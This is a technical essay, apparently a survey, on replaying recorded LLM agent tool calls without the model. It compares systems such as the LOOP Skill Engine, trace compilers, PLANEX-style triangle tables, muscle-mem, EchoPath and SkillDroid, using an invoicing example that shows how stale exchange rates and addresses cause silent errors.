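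File timestamps also need sorting into values to keep and values to ignore. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of a running program an agent should be allowed to revise. To compare the options from the same starting point, the researchers replayed the earlier part of each run in a fresh workspace and checked that it matched the recording. A fresh copy of a file gets new creation and access times, so a strict comparison would report differences irrelevant to the task. Their software normalises those times but preserves the original modification times that a task needs. For example, one task has the agent move files into folders by date, and a new modification time could put a file in the wrong folder. The software also records the raw clock differences, so the normalisation does not hide them.

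### Credentials that expire

Some arguments are designed to expire. A signed link, for example, is a web address that gives temporary access to a private file. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, writes the link's creation time and its lifetime in seconds into the address. The maximum lifetime is 604,800 seconds, or seven days, so a signed link recorded in March will fail when replayed in June. AWS's support pages show that an expired link returns the error code AccessDenied and the message "Request has expired".

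A link made with a temporary token stops working when the token expires, even if the expiry time in the link's address is later (AWS, *Why does the presigned URL for my Amazon S3 bucket expire*). A replay program that checks only the address may therefore treat an expired link as valid.

A replay that fetches a file through an expired link gets an error. But if step 5 had e-mailed the client a signed link to the invoice instead of an attachment, a replay could send an expired link without getting one. The e-mail tool doesn't open links, so it would still return "sent", and the error would appear only when the client clicked. The firm may not find out until the client complains or fails to pay.

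A service issues a session token at login and requires it with each later request. Most APIs reject an expired token with an error. A website may instead redirect the request to its login page, which a page-fetching tool may return as an ordinary result. One-time codes, used as a second proof of identity, nearly always produce a visible error when replayed, because each works only once or for a short time. Several wrong attempts may also lock the account.

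The remedy is to obtain a new credential during the replay. If the recording includes the login, the replay program can log in again and pass the new token to the later calls. If the agent was already logged in when recording began, no recorded step produces a token, and the developer has to add a login step. If the login requires a code from an authenticator app, a program with access to the app's stored secret can generate a new code from the secret and the current time. If the code is sent by text message, the program has to read the new message. The recording then doesn't need to contain the old credentials, which anyone who could read the file could use if they still work.

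## The case for replaying without the model

A replay program can log in again or work out today's date without calling a model. Supporters of model-free replay think it can handle nearly everything in a recurring job this way. They argue that the job needs the same tools in the same order each time, with only a few values changed, so running the model again adds cost and another chance of error. Wang and colleagues write that a model's reasoning is "most valuable for authoring a workflow, not for re-executing it". Replay also makes review worthwhile, because a firm that checks one recording carefully knows which calls will run next time, whereas an agent may do something different on every run.

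### Does the model cause most of the variation?

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model. On a scale where 1 means all ten runs match, tool order averaged 0.87 and arguments averaged 0.69. When a model's tool order scored 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it scored lower. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, and many were harmless, such as "Alice" versus "alice".

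These results support the view fairly well, since the order of calls was mostly stable and variation in it was associated with mistakes. Khatchadourian's data-repair cases are less favourable, because the model made the same calls in the same order on only 26% of them. Supporters of replay can take that inconsistency as a reason to remove the model, but it also means that a recording captures only one of several paths, and the next case may need a different one. Yagubyan's tools never changed, so that experiment measured variation caused by the model but not by changes in the outside world.

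The variation also affects outcomes. In *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026), an agent did 120 data-analysis tasks three times each. Only 82% of the repeat runs ended in the same state as the first. Programs that a coding agent had written from successful runs ended in the same state every time, and the benchmark's grader marked every run correct.

### How the LOOP Skill Engine works

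Wang and colleagues' software, the LOOP Skill Engine, lets the user type an interval and a task, such as a weather query every thirty minutes. The model does the task once, under instructions that make the run easier to replay. It must first get the current time from the date command, read a file before adding to it, and write whole files with write_file instead of changing passages with edit_file. The engine intercepts and records each tool call during this run.

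The engine then saves the recording only if it has at least one write_file call, no edit_file calls and no error words in any result. Otherwise the engine saves nothing, and the model does the job again next time.

The effect of edit_file does depend on the file's contents at replay, which is why Wang and colleagues ban it. But edit_file fails with an error if the passage has changed, while the tool they allow instead overwrites the change without reporting it.

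If the recording passes, the engine looks for values that should change. It first collects the results of all the calls and the contents of the files the agent read. It then searches the text of each write_file call for exact copies of earlier results and replaces each with a placeholder, starting with the longest results. In the paper's example, one result is "Beijing, sunny, 25C" and another is "Beijing". If the engine replaced "Beijing" first, the longer result would no longer match, and "sunny, 25C" would stay in the recording permanently.

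The engine also looks for timestamps, and it drops the calls to the date command because it can read the clock itself. There are four placeholders:

| Placeholder | What the engine fills in at replay |
|---|---|
| current_time | the date and time |
| current_date | the date |
| step_N_result | whatever step N has just returned |
| prev_content | the present contents of the file that the recording reads |

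To replay the job, the engine goes down the list, fills in the placeholders and runs each call. If a call fails, the engine logs the error and tries again when its scheduler next runs, which it does every 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues describe a fallback to the model at every stage, including replay, but their list of failure cases uses it only for problems with the first run or the recording. So if the firm has revoked the job's permission to send e-mail, the engine keeps retrying a call that cannot succeed. If each retry starts from the first step, it also repeats the writes that already succeeded.

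The savings grow the more often a job runs, reaching 99.98% of tokens over a month for a job that runs every five minutes. Running times also vary less in replay. The slowest 1% of weather queries took at least 16.7 seconds with the model and at least 1.4 seconds without it.

The paper's title claims 99% success. Its experiments measured token use, running time, the sequence of tools and whether jobs kept running after a failure. None checked whether the replays produced the right output.

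### The invoicing job in the LOOP engine

Applying the published rules by hand shows what the engine would do with the invoicing job. Wang and colleagues did not run this as an experiment.

The March recording passes validation because it has a write_file call, no edit_file call and no error words. But the engine finds nothing to replace. The only write_file text is "920 euros, due 1 April 2026", which contains neither the rate of 0.92 nor the client's row. The ledger entry and the client's address are arguments of other tools, which the engine doesn't search. The June replay therefore sends the same wrong bill as a replay with no placeholders.

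A run that follows the engine's own instructions replays better. For example, the agent might get the date first, write dates in the form 2026-03-02, state the exchange rate on the invoice, and update the ledger by reading the file and writing it back with one more line.

| Recorded value | What the engine does with it | Replay on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| invoice date, 2026-03-02 | replaces it with current_date | 2026-06-02, correct |
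| exchange rate, 0.92 | replaces it with the result of get_rate | 0.88, correct |
| earlier lines of the ledger | replaces them with the file's present contents | correct |
| amount, 920 euros | finds no match and keeps it | 920 euros, should be 880 |
| due date, 2026-04-01 | has no placeholder for "thirty days later" | 2026-04-01, should be 2026-07-02 |
| client's address in send_email | does not search this call | the old address |

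The ledger is better because it keeps the bookkeeper's entries from the spring. But the client's invoice now lists 1,000 dollars at a rate of 0.88 as 920 euros, although that rate gives 880 euros.

The weather query works because its log entry is the time followed by an exact copy of a result. When the model writes something in its own words, the text matches no earlier result, so the engine repeats it unchanged in every replay. Wang and colleagues recommend the engine for jobs including health checks and report generation. Suppose that on the first run of a health check, the model reads a status page and writes "all services are running". The replay then logs that sentence every ten minutes with a new timestamp, even during an outage.

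### What the theorem and the success model establish

The paper's main theorem concerns S, a recording that has passed validation and received its placeholders. For any two times t₁ and t₂,

|Replay(S, t₁)| = |Replay(S, t₂)| = |S.steps|

where the bars count steps. The proof goes through the steps in turn. The arguments of the first step are constants or come from the clock, and each later step depends only on the clock, earlier results and the file contents. Since the list has no branches, its length cannot change.

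The proof also assumes that every remaining tool is deterministic, which an exchange-rate service is not. The theorem covers only the number and order of steps, not their effect, and it holds even without that assumption. A second theorem shows that simultaneous writes cannot corrupt the scheduler's configuration file, but it doesn't cover the files that the jobs write.

The claim about reliability rests on a separate calculation. Let p be the chance that the model does the job correctly on any one run. If the model does all K runs, the chance that every run is right is p^K. With replay, Wang and colleagues give the chance as

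p × 1^(K−1) = p

With p = 0.98 and 100 runs, that is 0.13 for the model and 0.98 for replay.

The 1 in this formula means that a recording which was right once is right on every later run, "barring infrastructure failure". Wang and colleagues justify it by calling the model the only source of non-determinism. But the exchange rate and the client's address change without any help from a model. Let d be the chance, before each later run, of a change that makes the recording wrong and that nobody notices. The chance that all K runs are right is then

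p × (1 − d)^(K−1)

With an illustrative d of 0.01, this gives 0.98 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.36. For the invoice, d is close to 1 because the exchange rate changes nearly every quarter.

Even 0.36 looks better than the model's 0.13, but a broken recording stays broken. An agent that makes a mistake on one run may well get the next one right, whereas a replay repeats its mistake until someone replaces the recording. The average number of wrong runs therefore gives a different ranking:

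| 100 runs, p = 0.98 | Chance that all are right | Average number of wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| the model does every run | 0.13 | 2 |
| replay, and nothing changes | 0.98 | 2 |
| replay, with a 1% chance of an unnoticed change before each later run | 0.36 | 38 |

The table assumes that the live agent handles changes by reading current data, and that nobody repairs the recording. If nothing changes, replay and the live agent average the same number of wrong runs, but replay has a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 100. Careful review of the first run removes that 2%, which is a strong argument for replay in a stable environment. With the 1% chance of change, though, replay averages about 37 wrong runs even if the first run is perfect.

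Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits besides the lack of output checks. Their recordings cannot branch, and hand-written patterns find only some of the values that should change. A poor first run stays in the recording permanently. The engine also assumes a single scheduler, so two uncoordinated copies could each send the client an invoice.

They propose remedies but did not test them. One is to add conditions before a step, such as whether a file exists. This would not help in June, when clients.csv exists but has different contents. Another is to check each output against a schema and return the task to the model if it doesn't fit, but "920 euros" would pass because it has the right format. Having a model look for the variables is more promising, because it could recognise 920 as 1,000 × 0.92.

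Recording the job again periodically limits how long an error can last. In the example above, a new recording every ten runs would cut the average number of wrong runs from 38 to about 6, but would require ten model runs instead of one. That schedule makes sense for a job that runs every half hour, but a quarterly invoice would go two and a half years between recordings.

### Programs written from recorded runs

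Some newer systems have a model study one or more runs and write a program, instead of replaying the recorded arguments. The program can contain "fee × rate" where the recording has 920, and it does later runs with little or no help from a model.

The best results come from *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026). Using AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the paper covers three kinds of request: following musicians who meet certain conditions, moving an alarm, and deleting songs by release year. For each kind, a model received 14 to 17 successful runs, including the agent's reasoning, then wrote a program and corrected it until the program's effects matched the recorded ones.

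The researchers then tried the programs on 30 new cases with different users and data. AppWorld checks the final state of the apps and looks for unintended changes, which Wang and colleagues' tests did not measure. The programs solved all 30 cases and the original agent solved 29. A typical run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The programs paid for themselves after 31 to 50 runs. Two of the programs still called a small model once or twice per run to answer a narrow question, such as which of the listed genres the user meant.

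This is good evidence that a job can still work when the data changes, without an agent in charge. However, the test covered only a limited kind of drift, because every wording in it had also appeared in the recorded runs and the apps worked the same way throughout.

The model also needed more than one recording to write a reliable program. Given a single run, it wrote an alarm program that solved 4 of 10 cases and a song program that solved 2 of 10. The alarm recording contained one type of alarm, moved in one direction, and the model wrote both into the program as fixed values. With three runs, both programs solved all ten cases. The invoice's due date poses the same problem, since one recording cannot show which rule produced it.

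Sabouri and colleagues found that a description of the task can make up for a lack of recordings. Programs written from one recorded run alone worked on the case they came from but failed on some new ones. Programs written from the request template, which marks the parts that vary, solved all the new cases even without a recording. Adding the recorded run to the template mainly reduced the number of model calls.

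They also found a mistake that a recording can preserve. One task asked for a comparison of percentage growth, but the agent compared totals. Both methods gave the same answer that time, so the grader accepted the run, and a reviewer who looked only at the result would have missed the error too. A coding agent then wrote instructions based on that run, and an agent that followed them scored 67% on that type of task, against 87% for an agent without instructions.

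In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) are more cautious about what a program may infer. Their system links two calls only if the first is the only possible source of a value in the second. If the recordings leave an irreversible action unclear, the system does not write a program. In one task, the agent had to apply a list of songs to a playlist, but the recordings did not show whether it added or removed them, so the system did not write one.

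In another task, which requested money from a contact, they built the workflow from two of three runs and tested it on the third, repeating this for each possible pair. In one test, the recipient appeared only in an address book that neither of the other two runs had used. The workflow reported that it could not continue and requested no money. That is much better than sending a request to the wrong person, but two tasks are too few to show how often the method works.

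### Repair triggered by errors

Another answer to drift is to run without the model until something breaks, then ask the model to fix it. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) proposes this for websites. A model reads a simplified version of the page once and writes a list of browser steps. A person reviews the list, and an ordinary program runs it. As with a recording, the model reasons once, but here it writes the steps before anyone has carried them out.

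For a five-step job on 500 profiles, Chundru estimates $150 in model costs for an agent, $15 with heavy caching and less than 10 cents for the compiled version. The model produced a usable list of steps in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business listings, 8 of 10 at filling in forms and 47 of 50 at identifying a site's technology. When those lists ran, between 95% and 98% of the results were correct.

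Each step finds its button or field through a selector, a rule such as "the element with this label". If the selector matches nothing, the program stops and the model supplies a new selector without changing the order of the steps. An interrupted run or extracted data in the wrong format would also bring the model back. Chundru describes these uses of the model as part of the design but lists automatic recompilation as future work, and the tests did not measure it. Chundru calls the need for recompilation "operationally negligible", arguing that sites make major changes only once or twice a year, but gives no measurements of how often selectors fail.

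In *AutoRPA*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested repair, but only while building the program. An agent first completes a task in a phone app or on a website. One model then turns each action into a search, so that "click element 2" becomes "find the button labelled OK and click it", and another model writes a function from the result. The system tries the function on more tasks of the same type. When the function fails, the agent finishes the task from that point, and a model uses this demonstration to correct the function, up to three times.

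In one example, the agent created a note called final_quick_eagle.md, and the first version of the function assumed that every file name ended in ".md". The next task asked for a ".txt" file. The function checked the extension, so it stopped with an error. Without that check, it would have saved the note with the wrong extension and reported success. The revised version took the extension as an input.

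With GPT-5, the full system solved 75.9% of test tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 types of phone task. The agent alone solved 74.1% and used about five times as many tokens. When the system has no verified function for a task, it sends the task to the agent. With GPT-4.1, it produced a verified function for only 53.4% of the task types. Those functions succeeded on 88.3% of new tasks, so verified functions still failed about one time in nine.

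AutoRPA's repairs also depend on the benchmark reporting whether the task succeeded after each attempt, which exposes a wrong result even if the program ran without an error. Most real jobs lack this signal, and Chen and colleagues list the need for it among their system's limitations. A deployed replay of the invoicing job would not have it either. On 2 June, all five calls return success, so repair never starts. A web version would have the same problem, because the "Amount" field is still there and accepts 920.

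*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) reports both visible and silent failures in one experiment. A model wrote programs for 84 tasks from written instructions, without seeing a run. In 32 tasks, a program failed visibly and the model recovered by doing the work itself. In another 10, a program returned a wrong answer without an error, and 9 of those tasks scored zero. These wrong answers came from the model's bad guesses rather than drift, but a repair system that waits for an error misses wrong answers from either cause.

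Ni and colleagues then built a system that compiles a program from one completed run and tests it in a fresh environment before reuse. On repeats of the same requests, it used 74% to 81% fewer tokens, depending on the model, with similar scores. It calls the model back when a program fails twice, runs out of time or leaves out an expected output. An output of 920 euros would meet none of these conditions. To catch it, the replay would need to compare the recorded rate with the current one before writing the invoice.

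## The case for checking the current state before each step

Comparing the recorded exchange rate with the current one is a state check. People who favour such checks treat a recording as an entry in a cache, a store of finished work that a program reuses instead of repeating it. Adding an entry is easy, but it is hard to know when the entry has gone out of date, and hypermodern-dev calls checking for this, or cache validation, "the critical question" for tool calls. If the facts behind the recording still hold, the calls can run without a model. Otherwise, the replay stops and the program falls back to having the model do the task.

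Checking the current state before each step allows for more change than model-free replay does. The exchange rate may move, colleagues may edit files and websites may rearrange their buttons, as long as the replay program detects the change before it acts. The program can also stop without an error, so it could stop the June invoice even though all five calls would succeed.

### Working out what the remaining steps need

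The oldest exact method comes from robotics. Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute had a mobile robot called Shakey that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS planned its actions, and another called PLANEX carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a first version of PLANEX that ran only the part of a plan the task still needed. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explained how to identify that part from a stored plan.

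STRIPS describes each action by the facts it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. For example, to go through a door, a robot must be in one of the two rooms the door connects. Afterwards, it is in the other room and no longer in the first. A program can use these descriptions to work out which facts must be true now for the rest of a plan to succeed. These are the facts that a remaining step or the goal needs and that no earlier remaining step makes true.

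The last three calls of the invoicing job can serve as an example. Suppose the replay program already fills in the right dates.

| Step | Needs | Supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. write_file | the rate is 0.92 | invoice.txt holds this quarter's bill |
| 2. append_line | the rate is 0.92; the ledger has no line for this quarter | the ledger lists the bill |
| 3. send_email | invoice.txt holds this quarter's bill; the recorded address is current | the client has the bill |
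| Goal | the ledger lists the bill; the client has the bill | |

Let K₄ be the goal, and let Kᵢ be the set of conditions that must hold just before step i. Working backwards from the goal,

Kᵢ = needs(i) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − supplies(i))

provided that step i makes nothing in Kᵢ₊₁ false. A blog post that shares the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gives this rule and notes that Waldinger later defined it formally as goal regression. For the invoicing job it gives:

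| Set | Conditions that must hold |
|---|---|
| K₃, before send_email | invoice.txt holds the bill; the address is current; the ledger lists the bill |
| K₂, before append_line | the rate is 0.92; the ledger has no line for this quarter; invoice.txt holds the bill; the address is current |
| K₁, before write_file | the rate is 0.92; the ledger has no line for this quarter; the address is current |

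The condition on invoice.txt is missing from K₁ because write_file supplies it. Only the last call uses the address, but it is in all three sets because no step supplies it. A program that checked only the conditions for the next call would discover the new address just before sending the e-mail, after changing both files. Checking K₁ reveals the problem before the first write.

Fikes and colleagues call these sets kernels and read them from a triangular table. Each action has a column listing the facts it adds, and the rows show which of those facts remain true until each later action. A column on the left lists the facts that must be true from the start.

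PLANEX tests the kernels from the goal backwards. It stops if the goal already holds. Otherwise it finds the latest kernel that is true, runs the next action and tests again, so it can skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that have failed. In the invoicing job, a replay ten minutes after the original run would send nothing because the goal would already hold. After a crash between the ledger entry and the e-mail, K₃ would be true and the program would send only the e-mail. On 2 June no kernel is true, because the rate is 0.88 and invoice.txt still holds the March bill. PLANEX would then call STRIPS to make a new plan, just as a replay program would fall back to the model.

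The method also ignores irrelevant changes. STRIPS has to prove that an action's preconditions hold, and only the facts used in that proof go into the kernel. A new telephone number for another client therefore wouldn't block the invoice, although it would under Liu and colleagues' rule.

The same proofs show which values in a plan may change. Fikes and colleagues describe a robot that goes into the next room and pushes a box back into the first. Their program replaces every room, door and box with a separate parameter, then repeats the proofs to see which parameters must be equal. In the resulting plan, the robot must enter the room where the box is but may push the box into a third room. A value stays fixed if an action works only with that value. If the robot finds a door locked, PLANEX may be able to use the same plan with a different door.

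Fikes and colleagues considered making a new plan after every action, which would remove many of these problems, but decided it would take too many resources. Advocates of replay make the same argument against calling an LLM at every step. The method Fikes and colleagues chose instead has kept its appeal. *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) proposed a robot programming language based on it because its rationale "still seems relevant", and the blog post reports that a recent planner built on goal regression outperformed leading planners.

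An LLM agent's tools lack the descriptions that make the method exact. The Stanford researchers wrote down what each robot action required and changed, and they kept a model of the robot's world where a program could look up facts. An e-mail tool's schema defines its inputs but doesn't require the address to be current. To confirm that the client has the bill, a program would have to search the sent mail or find other evidence.

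### Where the conditions come from

The simplest solution is for the developer to write the conditions. In muscle-mem, the library that edunteman announced in May 2025, the developer attaches a check to each tool. Each check has two functions. The first, capture, collects selected features of the environment, which the library stores with the recorded call. At replay, capture runs again, and the second function, compare, tests whether the new features are close enough to the old ones. Compare can return either a yes-or-no result or a number.

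A check can run before a call or after it. When a task arrives, the library also uses the pre-call checks to decide whether a stored run fits. If none fits, the agent does the task and the library records its calls for next time. edunteman compares the library to a just-in-time compiler, which prepares a fast version of code while the code is running.

In the documentation's example, a recorded call can be replayed only within one second of its recorded time. An agent greets nine names, each call takes a tenth of a second, and capture stores the time. If the second run starts immediately, each call comes about 0.9 seconds after its recorded counterpart, so the replay goes ahead. After a three-second pause, the agent takes over instead. With eleven names, even an immediate second run would exceed the limit, although nothing relevant had changed. hypermodern-dev calls the example contrived,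 but it shows that the library enforces whatever rule the developer writes, even one unrelated to safety.

For the invoicing job, the developer could set capture to fetch the exchange rate before write_file and read the client's address before send_email. On 2 June, compare would find a rate of 0.88 instead of the recorded 0.92 and block the replay. A check after write_file could miss the error. If it compared invoice.txt with the file the agent wrote in March, the wrong bill would pass because both files contain "920 euros".

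Feng and colleagues propose a wider range of checks for AgentRR, their design for recording and replaying agent runs. They distinguish four kinds, which would apply to the invoicing job roughly as follows:

| Kind of check | What it verifies | Possible check for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| execution flow | the run stays within the permitted workflow | no e-mail goes out before the invoice exists |
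| state preconditions | the conditions for an action hold | the client's recorded address is current |
| data and parameters | the values fit the task | the amount is the fee times today's rate |
| safety invariants | the limits hold however the run varies | each client gets one invoice, however often a loop repeats |

The third kind of check is valuable because it compares a value with the current task, not just the old run. It would reject 920 euros in June even if nobody had thought to compare exchange rates. But it requires someone to know how the amount is calculated.

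A check in AgentRR can be code, or a description in ordinary language that a small model applies. A user can write it, or a model can derive it from the user's description and the recordings. Feng and colleagues want users to audit the checks because the safety of the replay depends on them, so they want the checks to be much smaller than the agent's model.

AgentRR also stores recordings at different levels of detail. A concrete recording contains exact clicks or calls and runs quickly, but needs an environment very similar to the original. An abstract one describes the procedure and leaves a model to work out the actions. The system is meant to choose the most concrete recording that still succeeds reliably. If the firm's invoicing website changed its layout, AgentRR would drop the recorded clicks and instruct a model to fill in the amount and the due date.

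The paper doesn't measure how well the checks or this choice work. Its case study is a single online form, which OpenAI's computer-using agent failed to complete in about three minutes. Feng and colleagues say that AgentRR fills in the form quickly, but they give no running time, success rate or error rate. In the one rejection they describe, the check blocked a call to fill in the date after the gate. The call was technically possible, but no valid recording had used that order. This kind of rule prevents some mistakes, but it also rejects harmless variations that nobody has recorded.

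Researchers have since built versions of AgentRR for phones. *MobiAgent* (2025) uses one model to plan, one to choose actions and one to locate them on the screen, and it stores each model's output to give recordings at several levels. The paper reports that replay made the agent about as efficient as agents that call programs directly. In *Beyond Training* (2025), the replay program checks each stored action before using it. If a check fails, an agent completes the remaining steps, and the system stores the new actions as an alternative path or replaces the outdated ones. The agent should therefore have to take over only once after an app changes.

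### Checking a screen before each click

EchoPath, which Zhao and colleagues built for desktop programs, has the most detailed published checks. It stores a run only if the benchmark confirms that its result was right. A model then removes unnecessary steps, writes down the preconditions and expected effects, and marks which text inputs may change, such as a search term or a client's name. Everything else stays fixed, including the order of the steps, the menu choices and the keyboard shortcuts.

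When a new task arrives, EchoPath looks for a stored run with a similar purpose. It requires several conditions, such as a matching application name and a successful original run, and then calculates a score that must reach 0.75. Once all the conditions are met, they contribute 0.60 between them, so the score is

0.60 + 0.40 × similarity of the task descriptions

and the similarity must be at least 0.375. None of these terms depends on what is on the screen. A separate check compares the current screen with the stored starting state.

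A model may then decide whether to run the recording as it is, change the marked inputs or reject the recording. Its instructions are to reject a task that needs information the task doesn't supply. If the firm asked for an invoice "at today's rate", the model should reject the March recording because the request doesn't include the rate.

Before each click, EchoPath searches the screen for the stored image of the target, trying sizes from half to double the original. It accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.78 and exceeds that of the next-best match elsewhere on the screen by at least 0.02. If the "Send" button has moved, the program follows it. If a second identical "Send" button has appeared, neither match is clearly better, so the program doesn't click. But if the original button is gone and only a lookalike remains, the program may click the lookalike.

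The replay can fall back on a model at two levels. If the program can't find a target but the recorded step still makes sense, a model looks for that target, and may close a dialog that hides it. The replay then continues, which keeps most of the savings. If the wrong application is open, a required document is missing or a fixed value would have to change, a model plans the task from the current screen, and most of the savings are lost.

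Zhao and colleagues recorded 159 tasks and reran them at a lower screen resolution. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, EchoPath found the right recording every time and completed 145 tasks (91.2%). The median replay used 20,370 tokens, compared with about 572,000 for the first run, and took 127.5 seconds instead of about 270. Claude Code completed 92.8% of the tasks and Kimi Code 87.3%. Synapse, which gives the old run to a model as guidance, completed 91.8% but used a median of 586,386 tokens.

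These savings are large, with no obvious loss of reliability compared with Synapse. Still, the agent had completed all 159 tasks the first time, including the 14 that failed on replay. The replays used between 674 and 245,736 tokens, which suggests that some needed almost no help from a model and others needed a great deal. The results table doesn't separate the two groups.

Zhao and colleagues tested the individual checks on stored screenshots, without running the tasks:

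| Test | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| accept a compatible starting screen | 49 of 50 |
| accept a screen on which optional opening steps are already done | 46 of 50 |
| reject an incompatible starting screen | 39 of 50 |
| apply a permitted change of input | 50 of 50 |
| reject a change to a fixed value | 50 of 50 |

The most worrying result is in the third row, where the check accepted 11 of 50 incompatible screens. Most of the 50 should have been easy to reject, because the researchers took them from a different application whenever possible. A screen from the right application with the wrong data would presumably be harder to detect. The perfect scores for inputs show that the software obeys its list of permitted inputs, but not that a model chooses the right values, because the researchers supplied the proposed changes themselves.

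Image matching did better. Zhao and colleagues randomly rescaled 200 screenshots, and the program found the target in 190, always within 10 pixels of the right place. It rejected the other ten, mostly because the target resembled something else on the screen.

None of these experiments changed the underlying data. If the agent had typed the March invoice into a form, the June replay could pass every visual check and still enter 920, because the picture of a button doesn't show the exchange rate. Zhao and colleagues recommend EchoPath for stable environments with controlled software versions, and say they haven't yet shown that it is robust to broad interface changes.

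### Matching buttons by their properties

A phone app describes its buttons and fields to accessibility software, which gives a replay program something more informative than pixels to compare. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDroid*, use up to six properties of each recorded element. The developer's identifier has a weight of 0.40, the visible text 0.20, the description 0.15, the type 0.10, the enclosing element 0.10 and the position among its neighbours 0.05. The score is

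weight of the properties that match ÷ weight of the properties recorded

and the program normally picks the best element that scores at least 0.5. If the text of a fully described button changes from "Send" to "Send now", the button still matches, because the rule requires only that one text contain the other.

Of the 92 element descriptions in the experiment, 25 had no identifier. According to the paper, such descriptions depend on type, enclosing element and position. If a recording refers to the third row of a list in this way and someone adds a row at the top, the description still matches the third row perfectly, but that row now holds a different entry. No match threshold can solve this problem, which also affects line numbers.

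SkillDroid compares the screen with the recording at each step and responds according to the difference:

| Difference | Response |
|---|---|
| none | continue with the threshold of 0.5 |
| same app, some elements have moved | lower the threshold to 0.3 |
| same app, unexpected dialog | press a button such as "Allow", "OK" or "Skip" |
| different app | stop and let the model do the task |

The second and third responses help the replay finish at the risk of making a mistake. Lowering the threshold makes a wrong match more likely just when the interface has changed, a risk that Chen, Sun and colleagues accept. Pressing "OK" is harmless if the dialog is an advertisement, but it could delete a draft if the dialog is a deletion prompt.

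If the program can't find an element, a model handles that step and the replay resumes. This can happen at most twice in a row and five times in a run. After that, the model takes over the whole task, with a list of the completed steps so that it doesn't repeat them. SkillDroid also skips a step whose effect is already present, much as PLANEX does.

The researchers tested SkillDroid on 15 types of phone task over 150 rounds, varying the wording and some of the values. A separate program read the phone's state to see whether each task had succeeded. SkillDroid succeeded in 128 rounds, and the same agent without recordings succeeded in 93.

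| How SkillDroid did the task | Rounds | Succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| replay with no model calls | 35 | 35 | 36.0 s |
| replay after a model confirmed the choice of recording | 32 | 32 | 54.7 s |
| replay with model help on individual steps | 12 | 12 | 50.9 s |
| replay abandoned, model takes over | 29 | 22 | 113.2 s |
| model from the start | 42 | 27 | 84.0 s |

Chen, Sun and colleagues emphasise that replay succeeded in 79 of 79 rounds, but that figure excludes 29 rounds in which the program abandoned a replay. The model took over and succeeded in 22 of those, so 101 of all 108 attempts ended in success. The 79 successes are still meaningful because the independent check found no completed replay that had silently produced the wrong result. With so few rounds, though, the true rate of silent failure could be almost 4%.

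The comparison with the agent may also overstate the benefit of replay. The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which often repeated steps without making progress until it reached the 20-step limit. A current model would probably complete more of these tasks unaided, so replay would save time and money rather than prevent failures.

In ten rounds, the researchers interfered with the phone. SkillDroid succeeded in all four rounds with an unexpected dialog and in three of the four where they erased an app's data. It failed both times they revoked a permission, but those rounds involved creating or deleting contacts, and neither system ever created one. These disturbances mostly changed what SkillDroid had to click through, and didn't test whether it would notice a value that had become wrong.

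*Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (2026) checks each recorded action against both the current instruction and the current interface. It also scores success more strictly, by multiplying two rates:

overall success = success of the first run × success of the replay with fallback

The overall success rate can't exceed the success rate of the first run. EchoPath's 145 of 159 measures only how often replays succeed, because a failed first run never becomes a recording. A firm needs both rates to estimate how many of its tasks it can automate.

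### Knowing what to compare

A state check protects only against changes that somebody thought to look for. The developer of the invoicing job has to realise that the exchange rate matters and that another client's telephone number doesn't. A developer who understands the job well enough to write every check could perhaps write a program that calculates the amount and passes on the address without a recording.

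Detecting a change takes less knowledge than adapting to it. A program can detect that the rate has changed between 0.88 and 0.92 without having the formula for the invoice amount. To avoid choosing which facts to check, a developer could repeat every read in the recording and compare each result, or a hash of it (a short fingerprint), with the recorded one. On 2 June this would reveal both the new rate and the new address. It would also stop the replay if someone had corrected another client's telephone number, but then the model would do the invoice correctly and the firm would lose only the savings from replaying.

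Comparing every read still misses some errors. A replay ten minutes after the original run would pass the comparison and bill the client twice. Checking that the ledger has no line for the current quarter would prevent this, but the agent never read the ledger, so the comparison doesn't cover it. The due date didn't come from a read either, so it also needs a separate check.

A missing call is even harder to catch. If the agent had no reason to send a reminder in March, muscle-mem has no recorded call to attach a check to. The goal in a triangle table or a check on the final result could catch the omission, but only if someone knew reminders were part of the job and included the condition "every overdue invoice has a reminder".

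### What a wrong refusal costs

Fallback makes it reasonable to refuse a replay when in doubt. Let q be the probability that a recording is still valid after it has passed the check, S the saving from a correct replay and H the cost of a wrong one. Replay is worthwhile on average if

q × S > (1 − q) × H, or q > H / (S + H)

If a replay saves the firm 1 euro and a wrong bill costs 49 euros to correct, replaying is worthwhile only when q, the probability that the recorded call is still valid, is above 98%. A much looser check is enough for a weather log, where a wrong entry costs little.

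In EchoPath's test of starting screens, the check accepted 98% of compatible screens and 22% of incompatible ones. The share of accepted starts that are wrong therefore depends heavily on how often screens change. If one start in ten is incompatible, about 2.4% of accepted starts are wrong, which is slightly too many for the invoice example. If half are incompatible, the share rises to about 18%. These estimates are based on only 50 screens of each kind, and later checks may stop some of the bad replays.

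In SkillDroid's experiment, a replay that the program abandoned took 113.2 seconds on average, about 29 seconds longer than using the model from the start. A completed replay took 45.1 seconds. On these averages, trying replay first saves time if the program abandons fewer than about 57% of attempts, although the abandoned tasks may have been harder than the others. It abandoned 27% in the experiment.

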